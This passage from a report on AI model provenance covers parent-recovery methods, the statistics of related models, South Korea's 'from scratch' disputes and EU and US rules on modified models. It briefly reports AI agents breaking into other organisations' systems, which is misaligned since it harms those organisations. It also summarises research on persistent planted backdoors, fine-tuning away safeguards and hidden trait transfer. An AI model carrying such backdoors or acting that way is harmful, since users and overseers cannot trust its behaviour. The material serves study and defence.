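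### Missing parents

All these figures depend on publishers naming the parent, and most do not. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, reported that fewer than 30% named a parent.

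Estimates of how many models have a model card differ more. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, whereas the atlas paper says in one place that over 50% of models lack one and in another that over 60% do. The studies used data from different dates and may have treated nearly empty cards differently. Laufer and colleagues counted cards as short as 11 characters. A model can also have a card that doesn't name its parent.

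Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen developed MoTHer, a method that recovers the missing links from weights alone. It first calculates the distance between the weights of each pair of models, averaged across layers. In a test family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between the models on the true family tree.

Distance alone cannot tell parent from child, so the method needs another clue. The researchers noticed that extreme weights become more common during general training and less common during specialised fine-tuning. They measured this using kurtosis, which for a layer's weights w with mean μ is

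k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where E means the average over the layer. The weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) have a kurtosis of 1, while (−3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3), with two extreme values, have a kurtosis of 3. The method adds up the kurtosis of the layers, and between a parent and a fine-tuned child, the model with the higher total is probably the parent.

MoTHer then looks for the tree that connects all the models with the smallest total distance, penalizing links that run against the kurtosis clue. The researchers tested it on over 500 models, nearly all image classifiers they had fine-tuned themselves. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction. Accuracy was 94% for fully fine-tuned models, 96–100% for models fine-tuned with LoRA, 83% for a collection that mixed the two, and 79% for a deeper family of 121 models. On five public versions of the image generator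 Stable Diffusion, the method got one link wrong.

These are good results for a method that uses no documentation, but the test was easier than mapping Hugging Face would be. The researchers gave the method the number of families and whether each model had come from general or specialised training. The method also allows each model only one parent, so it cannot represent merges.

Bin Adil and Aamir found that merges are easy to misread when a parent is missing from the candidates. Their tool correctly traced AlphaMonarch-7B entirely to its parent, Monarch-7B. When they gave it only more distant ancestors, it assigned one grandparent a 44% share, which reflected the model's older ancestry rather than how it was made.

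Scale is another obstacle, because 1.86 million models form about 1.7 trillion pairs. A first comparison that takes little compute could narrow the search. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that needs only 250 runs of each model and can flag models that may be related. The fingerprint also works for models that share no weights, so a researcher would need a weight test to confirm that a flagged pair shares ancestry.

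### Why related models are not independent evidence

Suppose a researcher tests ten open-weight models and all ten give the same dangerous advice about a medicine. If half of all separately trained models would give that advice, the probability that ten independent models would all give it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the ten models are independent, the result therefore suggests that more than half of separately trained models would give it.

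Now suppose that all ten came from one parent and that fine-tuning left this behaviour unchanged. The probability that all ten give the advice is then one half, the same as for the parent alone, so the researcher learns no more from testing all ten than from testing one.

In practice, fine-tuning changes some behaviour, so related models are usually neither identical nor independent. If the scores of any two models in a sample of n have a correlation of ρ, the sample gives as precise an average as

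n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. If scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the researcher might calculate a standard error of 3.2 points for the average, when the true figure is about 9.1. Testing more models from the same family hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25 independent ones.

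Horwitz and colleagues provide evidence that related models perform alike. They studied about 17,500 models related to Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They predicted each known score from the scores of the model's closest relatives on the family tree. The correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.86 using one relative and 0.89 using five. The average error using five relatives was 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the tree.

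The formula uses the correlation between members of a family relative to models in general. The 0.86 figure measures how well close relatives predict differences within one family, so a researcher should not simply put it into the formula. The correlation also depends on the trait. Two sibling models may have almost the same factual knowledge but refuse very different requests.

A simple remedy is to average the results within each family and count each family once. This requires knowing which models belong to each family, which provenance tests can help identify when model cards do not. Models from different families may still be alike because they were trained on the same text, as with the two separately trained Pythia models. Researchers therefore also have to consider training data.

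Related models can be better for some studies. To find out whether medical fine-tuning makes models less cautious, a researcher could compare several children of one parent, some with medical training and some without. The shared parent rules out many other explanations for a difference in caution. But the result may apply only to that parent, so the researcher would need to repeat the comparison in other families.

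### Tracing inherited flaws

When someone finds a flaw in a popular model, it makes sense to check its descendants for the same flaw. Horwitz and colleagues propose using a map of models to flag the descendants of a biased model. They did not test whether those descendants would have the bias, and experiments on other traits show that descendants sometimes inherit them and sometimes don't.

Some flaws survive extensive further training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts chosen to provoke it. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers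 planted it deliberately, the experiment does not show how often accidental flaws persist.

A derived model can also have a flaw that its parent lacked. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened models' safeguards, though less. Good safety results for a parent model are therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned version is safe.

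Traits can also pass between related models through data that appears unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on the sequences. This training raised the share of responses in which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to about 60%. In another version, the first model had learned harmful behaviour, and some of that behaviour also passed to the copy through filtered numbers.

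The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but they reportedly started from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose that both models start from weights θ₀ and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ. Let J be the table of numbers describing how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

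ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this change by Δ, position by position, and adding up the results gives η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the examples are only numbers. If the student started from other weights, its own J would be different and the argument would no longer hold.

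A shared base can therefore matter even when neither model is the other's parent. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same open-weight model, and one later trains its version on text generated by the other company's version. Filtering the text for visible problems may not stop a hidden trait from passing between them. This risk should be lower for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, because its teacher, R1, was not a Qwen model. A student with a different base from its teacher can still learn whatever is explicit in the text, including mistakes and bad advice.

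When a security team finds a flaw in a model, it can use evidence of derivation to choose which other models to check, but it still has to test each one for the flaw. Most models do not name a parent, so a search of model cards would miss many descendants. A provenance scan could find some of these. The team could sensibly start with quantised copies, which have usually changed least. It can repeat the test that revealed the flaw in the parent, with some variations in case fine-tuning has altered how the flaw appears.

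A backdoor is harder to rule out. If the team knows the trigger, they can try it on every descendant. If they don't, a model can pass all the ordinary tests and still contain the backdoor, so for important uses the owner may decide to rebuild the model from a different parent.

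## What happened when South Korea required models built from scratch?

The makers of Llama3-V and Pangu mainly risked their reputations. In South Korea, a company that built on another model without disclosing it could also lose government money and processors, because the government was paying for models that were not derived from foreign ones.

The government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the aim as a model that Korean organisations can train, modify and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to judge them every six months, drop the weakest and give more resources to the rest until two remained.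 For the first round, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 processors from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on training data.

In the project notice, the Ministry of Science and ICT asked for a domestic model whose developers had done everything "from model design to pre-training", and excluded models made by fine-tuning foreign ones (Digital Today). People called this the "from scratch" requirement, although AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) noted that the guidelines did not explicitly demand that models be built from scratch. The notice was much less clear about whether a team could borrow one component, a design or some code, and disputes over all three began soon after the teams presented their models on 30 December 2025.

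### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some LayerNorm weights in the two models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. If Ko was right, Upstage had broken the rule that models be built from scratch.

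LayerNorm weights belong to a network's normalisation layers. Solar and GLM both use a simple kind. For a list of n numbers x, the output in position i is

yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / √(Σxⱼ² / n)

The division scales the whole list to a standard size, and the weight γᵢ then enlarges or shrinks position i. Developers usually start every γᵢ at 1, and training tends to leave these weights positive. Most other weights are scattered around zero, so when weights from two unrelated models are multiplied position by position, the positive and negative products largely cancel. LayerNorm weights produce hardly any negative products, so little cancels even when the models are unrelated.

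The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let c be the standard deviation of a model's LayerNorm weights divided by their average. For two models A and B whose weights vary independently, the expected cosine is roughly

1 / √((1 + c_A²)(1 + c_B²))

If c is 0.18 in both models, this comes to 0.97. Two unrelated models could therefore match Ko's figure if their LayerNorm weights were typically within about 20% of their average.

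### Upstage's reply

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the next day at a public session that about 70 people attended and some 2,000 watched online (Digital Today). Kim argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in independent models, and that those Ko had compared made up only about 0.0004% of Solar. That percentage is about right, since Solar has 48 layers with two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm weights in each, or about 393,000 of its 102 billion weights.

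Kim went further and said that the remaining 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That does not follow, because Ko had not compared the rest. The small percentage was only the share of the model that the accusation covered.

Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar's has 196,000 entries and GLM's has about 150,000. They share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar's, whereas Kim said that tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. The comparison reasonably answered the charge that Upstage had reused Zhipu's tokenizer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the other weights were reused, because a developer can give an existing model a new tokenizer and continue training it.

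The training records were better evidence. Kim showed logs, checkpoints and curves of the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss started high and fell, while scores on the exam-style MMLU questions rose (KoreaTechDesk). A model with random weights gives each of the 196,000 tokens in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its loss should start near ln(196,000), or about 12.2. A fine-tuned copy of GLM would normally start far lower, because it could already predict text. Logs can be forged, but an examiner can run Upstage's checkpoints to see whether they perform as the logs indicate.

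Ko apologised on 3 January, admitting to having published before checking the claim further.

### Sionic AI's second analysis

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later withdrew the technical argument as well. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with a Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before calculating the cosine. This removes the resemblance that comes just from all the weights being positive. For instance, the lists (1, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 1.2) have a cosine of 0.98 but a correlation of about −0.65.

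The company also added the two controls that the first analysis had lacked: INTELLECT-3, which another developer had made by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair of models | Known relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and child | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
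| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar had a higher cosine similarity to Microsoft's model than to GLM, the model Upstage had supposedly copied. The correlation of 0.01 is about what chance would produce between two lists of 4,096 numbers. Solar's layer 10 also resembled GLM's layer 30 about as much as GLM's layer 10, whereas in a copied model, layers with the same number should be noticeably more alike than other pairs.

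Fine-tuning had changed over 90% of the LayerNorm weights in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, so its perfect score was not the result of those weights being left unchanged. But INTELLECT-3 is only one derived model, and a long period of further training might lower the correlation more. Sionic AI therefore concluded that LayerNorm weights can neither prove nor rule out derivation, and recommended methods that examine more of the network. Both models are available to download, so anyone could run the tests that match individual hidden units.

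### Naver's borrowed encoder

The next accusation concerned Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which can interpret images as well as text. It uses a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into lists of numbers for the language model to process. Developers compared this encoder with one from Alibaba's Qwen family and found a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%, as Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*. The cosine similarity was close to the figure in the Solar case, but this time the resemblance remained after the subtraction. Naver acknowledged using the Qwen encoder.

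The correct version is Qwen2.5-VL, which Naver names in its technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026). The documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, also lists a Qwen2.5 encoder. Several press reports, including Digital Today's coverage of the result, instead name "Qwen 2.4".

Naver argued that it had developed the language model entirely itself and that the encoder was a replaceable part. It compared the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve, and said it had its own vision technology but had chosen Alibaba's encoder for compatibility and efficiency. Critics replied that an encoder also picks out what matters in an image, so it does some of the brain's work (The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*). Industry sources told the newspaper that the encoder accounted for about 12% of the model's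 parameters. That would be nearly 4 billion parameters, which seems high, since the encoder Naver later built has about 637 million.

A test that gave one score for the whole model could have missed the borrowing, because nobody had shown that the language part came from Qwen. The developers found it by comparing the encoders separately.

### The decision on 15 January

The ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an assessment by ten outside experts and 25 for user trials. The experts read each team's technical report and training logs. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points. On points alone, only NC AI would have been eliminated, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). The ministry also eliminated Naver for failing the independence criterion.

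Officials said teams could use open-source technology but had to initialise the weights (set them to fresh starting values) and then train them. Naver's encoder had started from Alibaba's trained weights. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, said a team using an existing open model should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with its own data (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*).

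Officials also gave the narrower reason that Naver had used the encoder in a frozen state, meaning without updating its weights. Jeong Haedong, a project manager at the state research-funding agency IITP, said this was the problem (Digital Today), and the ministry's press briefing, reproduced in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), included the same explanation. But Naver's engineers wrote that they had kept the 32B model's vision encoder unfrozen throughout training so that it could learn Korean writing and landmarks. The similarity figure is consistent with their account, since a frozen copy would score 100% against its exact original.

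The word "frozen" does fit the audio encoder in a second Naver model, the one the company called its main entry for the project. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) reports that Naver kept a pretrained audio encoder frozen but trained the Qwen vision encoder further. Officials may have confused the two encoders.

The two explanations imply different rules. If the offence was using frozen weights, a team could pass by training a foreign encoder a little more. That would not be enough if every component had to start from fresh weights. Only this second rule clearly covers the vision encoder in the 32B model.

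Naver told the ministry that it had its own encoders and had used little of Qwen's, but the ministry said this explanation came too late to count. The company accepted the decision and did not re-enter. In June 2026 it released a smaller model whose vision encoder it had trained from random weights on Korean and English images (NAVER, *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*, 2026). This supports Naver's claim that it could build a replacement, but it had not submitted one in time, and the ministry was judging the models it had received.

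### SK Telecom and the question of code

Critics accused SK Telecom of using code linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek in its 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1. The company replied that this was inference code, the software that runs a finished model, and had nothing to do with training the weights (Digital Today). Upstage faced a similar complaint about code from Zhipu and responded in the same way. AJP reported that the code in both cases came under permissive licences.

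Inference code has to follow the model's architecture, so shared code can be a sign of a shared design. SK Telecom disclosed in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) that it had adopted components that worked well in other large models, and cited DeepSeek's and Zhipu's work among its sources. The reported complaint against SK Telecom was about code and design, and did not claim that any weights matched.

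The ministry let both companies through. It said evaluators had criticised them for not properly crediting open-source work, but that this was an ethical shortcoming and not a reason to fail them. Upstage had meanwhile corrected the licence notice in its code.

### What should "from scratch" cover?

The ministry had three tests of independence, and a model could pass some and fail others. The technical test was whether the team had itself trained the model from initialised weights. The policy test was whether Korea could keep developing and running the model without outside control. The ethical test was whether the team had respected licences and disclosed its sources.

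Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued that the right to modify and operate a model matters more than whether its developer started from scratch (Digital Today). By that standard, Naver had a good case, since the Qwen model it drew on had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (AJP). Some critics worried that Alibaba might withdraw the licence, but Apache 2.0's copyright licence is irrevocable, so Alibaba could change the terms only for later versions. The ministry also accepted that the encoders were free of licence restrictions.

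Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the decision was predictable, because the government wanted these models for critical national infrastructure and could not accept a risk of technological dependence. Owning a copy of an encoder does not teach a team to build the next one. The ministry similarly said at its briefing that teams should do the training themselves and not free-ride on someone else's experience. If the government was paying for Korean engineers to learn to train large models, it makes sense that it cared about borrowed weights even when the licence allowed them.

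That purpose does not by itself determine where to draw the line. Naver used another Qwen model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, as the starting point for a program that scored the quality of its Korean training texts. None of that program's weights needed to end up in the finished model, but Naver still relied on Alibaba's training. Synthetic data raises the same issue, because a rule about initial weights does not limit which model generates the data. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data for Solar Open, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

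The rule also doesn't make sense if taken literally for a company's own models. Upstage discloses in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it started this model with about 2.3% of the parameters copied from the first Solar Open. A provenance test might reasonably link the two models, and the newer one would probably count as derived under Cisco's definition. But Upstage had trained the copied weights itself, so reusing them didn't make it dependent on a foreign developer.

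The ministry had not settled these rules beforehand. In early January it reportedly said it would look for random starting weights and a fully traceable training history. Days later, an official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. Kan and colleagues write that the teams had already submitted their models when the government decided that foreign architectures were acceptable but even auxiliary components needed fresh weights. The original notice supported the decision, since Alibaba, not a Korean team, had pretrained the encoder. Still, it would have been fairer to tell the teams how the rule applied to components before they chose them.

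### The August round

Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people, won the place left open by Naver. Ryu had promised clearer criteria for the second round, possibly with more points for teams that did more of the training themselves. But the four teams began work before the ministry published any details, and some participants complained that they did not know whether their technology would qualify (Digital Today). By June the ministry had consulted the industry to prevent another dispute.

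The ministry announced the results on 18 August 2026. The experts had again checked whether the models met minimum standards of technical, policy and ethical independence. The ministry had also raised a category covering independence and usability from 10 points to 15, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*. The published scores combine the two, so they do not show how much independence contributed to any team's total.

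In August the ministry eliminated Motif, which had the fewest points, although it had the best score on the international benchmark. SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points, Upstage with 69.9, LG AI Research with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8 (Kim, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*, 2026). Ryu attributed the elimination to usability and applicability, and praised the originality of Motif's algorithms and design (Money Today, *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?*, 2026). The ministry did not cite independence as the reason, whereas in January a team with enough points had failed on independence.

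Independence from foreign investors may also have influenced the scores. Kan and colleagues heard that some experts feared such investors could move Motif's technology abroad. Comparing weights could not address that concern, because it is about who will control the company in future.

### What decided the outcomes

The similarity scores helped identify what to investigate. Ko's score was misleading until Sionic AI compared it with scores for other pairs of models, while the score for Naver's encoder pointed to borrowing that the company then confirmed. Even a perfect test of Solar against GLM could have ruled out only GLM as a parent. Upstage's training records could show whether Solar had started from any trained weights, provided the records were genuine.

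Nobody disputed where Naver's encoder came from, and the ministry based its decision on the company's own technical report. The outcome depended on the wording of the rule and how officials read it. Naver could have passed with the same 99.51% similarity if they had required only the legal right to modify and run every component. SK Telecom could have failed, even without sharing any weights with DeepSeek, under a requirement that every team invent its own architecture.

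## When do AI safety laws ask whether a model is a modification of another?

South Korea's ministry wanted to know whether a team had started from another company's trained weights. The European Union's AI Act does not forbid this, but regulators may need to know a model's parent to decide which company is responsible for the model and how strict that company's duties are. California and New York have passed laws covering the very largest models, and both include the computing power used to train the parent in a modified model's total.

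### What the EU requires of a model's provider

Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. The total number of operations is the model's training compute.

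According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official page for that part of the Act, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) on request;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
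- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The provider must give companies that build on the model information about its intended tasks, its architecture and size, and the tools needed to run it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds the "provenance" of the training data to this list, meaning where the data came from, not which model the weights came from. The provider can protect its trade secrets. A company that thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to the AI Office.

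Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Commission presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and can add others it considers equally capable or influential. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

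### The open-source exemption

Providers of some open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The required information does not include the model's parent. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of disqualifying terms, including a ban on commercial use and a requirement to get further permission above a certain number of users.

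Meta's licence for Llama 4 therefore probably fails, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. The Kimi K3 licence probably fails too, because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement. The Kimi K2.5 licence is harder to classify, because its display clause requires only credit, which the Commission allows, but applies only to products above a certain size. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences have no such terms.

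A company that builds on a model released under one of these permissive licences may therefore have only the published files and descriptions to rely on. If the developer left out the parent model, the exemption gives the developer no reason to add it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result, so the Commission set out its interpretation in the guidelines, which it published in July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission uses

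C_mod / C_orig > 1/3

where C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_orig is the compute used to train the original model.

The test uses a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute. A fixed limit would therefore catch smaller changes to large models than to small ones.

Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute (C_orig) and can't estimate it compare their own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (a third of 10²⁵) if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² (a third of 10²³) otherwise. Most general-purpose models took more than 10²³ operations to train, so a modifier who doesn't know C_orig will usually face a lower limit than one who does.

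A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the stricter duties for such models.

The test applies only to companies other than the original provider. When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. If Meta fine-tunes one of its Llama models, the new version is a derived model under Cisco's Constitution but may not be a new model under the Act.

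Compute is a poor guide to whether a modification made a model more dangerous. Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on only ten examples, which took far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, because the one-third test is only indicative. But its FAQ suggests this would be unusual, since it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third.

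The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so companies have good reason to follow them.

### A worked example

For many language models, a good estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights (parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 32 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Its compute is

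6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴

This makes it a general-purpose model, but it is below the threshold for systemic risk. Another company then fine-tunes all the weights on one billion tokens, which takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰

The fine-tuning used about 1/15,000 of the original compute, so the company that did it does not become the provider. The original developer remains responsible for the general-purpose model.

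Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, the ratio depends only on the tokens. The second company would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to pass one third of the original compute. If it could not estimate the original compute, it would pass the fallback limit at about 174 billion tokens. Knowing the original compute would therefore change the answer only for a company that trained on between 174 billion and 5 trillion tokens. An ordinary fine-tune uses far fewer tokens than either limit.

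When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to use more than one third of the original model's training compute. Cursor's Composer 2 probably exceeds that limit. The company says only about a quarter of the model's total compute went into the Kimi base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the limit. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is therefore likely to be the provider of the modified model.

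The guidelines discuss a single modification and do not explain how to treat a model that several companies modify in turn. Suppose company B adds 30% of the original training compute and company C then adds another 30%. The final model has had 60% more training compute than the original, but neither company has passed the one-third threshold.

Measurement error can also matter. The Commission accepts compute estimates whose error is at most 30% of the reported number. If a company reports a ratio of 0.30 and both figures used to calculate it could be wrong by that much, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.56.

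### What a provenance test can add

A provenance test can provide evidence of an undeclared parent model. Under the EU's rules, this could matter most for a model near the systemic-risk threshold, because the European Commission requires providers to count the compute used to produce any weights they started from.

Suppose a company says it trained a model from scratch using 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the Commission would not presume systemic risk. A provenance test then indicates that the company started from the 32-billion-parameter model in the example above. Adding the 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations used to train that model brings the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

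This result would apply only if the company's model had inherited the other model's weights. If the company had instead distilled the other model into one with random starting weights, it would not have to count the compute used to train the other model. It would have to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data was public. Tests based on a model's answers cannot reliably tell inherited weights from imitation, so regulators would need training records or a test that compares the models' weights to determine the total compute.

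For most other models, a company gains little under the Act by hiding a parent, because claiming to have built a general-purpose model from scratch means accepting a provider's duties for the whole model. Someone who admits to a small modification has none of those duties, so a company might be tempted to falsely describe its own model as a light fine-tune of someone else's. A weight test that found no relationship between the two models would be good evidence against that claim.

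A provenance test cannot show how much compute a modifier used, so a regulator would have to get that figure from training records, invoices or the developer's documentation.

A test also cannot identify the legal provider. One company may have modified a model on another's behalf, in which case the Commission looks at facts such as who controls the weights. The original developer's release terms can also matter. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission would treat the second company as the model's provider even if it had not changed any weights.

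### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can now demand information, examine models, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply for that model.

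The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Article 53, and the Commission does not appear to have revised its one-third test.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The AI Office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. These companies could use it to submit evidence that a model has an undeclared parent.

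So far, public attention has been on security matters that don't depend on a model's ancestry. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that requests had covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The article, which relays a Euronews report, connects the requests sent to the two companies with incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

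The European Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or found a breach by early December 2026. It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with discussions about compliance. The procedural rules on time limits for fines were also still in draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

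A shortage of staff may limit what the AI Office can check. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The office is therefore more likely to investigate a model's ancestry after a complaint than to compare every new model with a catalogue of existing ones.

### California and New York

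California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law targets catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the full definition).

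The 32-billion-parameter model in the example would need about 35 times as much compute to reach this threshold, so neither it nor its fine-tuned version would be covered. Any fine-tune of a model just above 10²⁶ would also exceed the threshold, because the original compute counts towards the total.

That does not necessarily make whoever did the fine-tuning responsible under the law. California's duties apply to "frontier developers", and the definition appears to require that the developer itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. If one company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 7 × 10²⁵, the final model is above the threshold although neither company alone used that much. A provenance test could reveal the first company's contribution, but a court might still have to decide whether the second company counts as a frontier developer.

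Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that this version also covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation", if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. The definition included training a smaller model on a larger model's output, so it could have covered training on synthetic data as well as classic distillation.

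Under that version, a developer could have had legal duties because of the model it distilled, even if its own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators would have needed a way to detect distillation, which most tests that compare weights miss.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed the distillation rule before it took effect, along with a requirement that a frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. New York's definition of a frontier model now follows California's. In both states, the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers will have to file disclosures,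 publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents.

| Law | Fine-tuned model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
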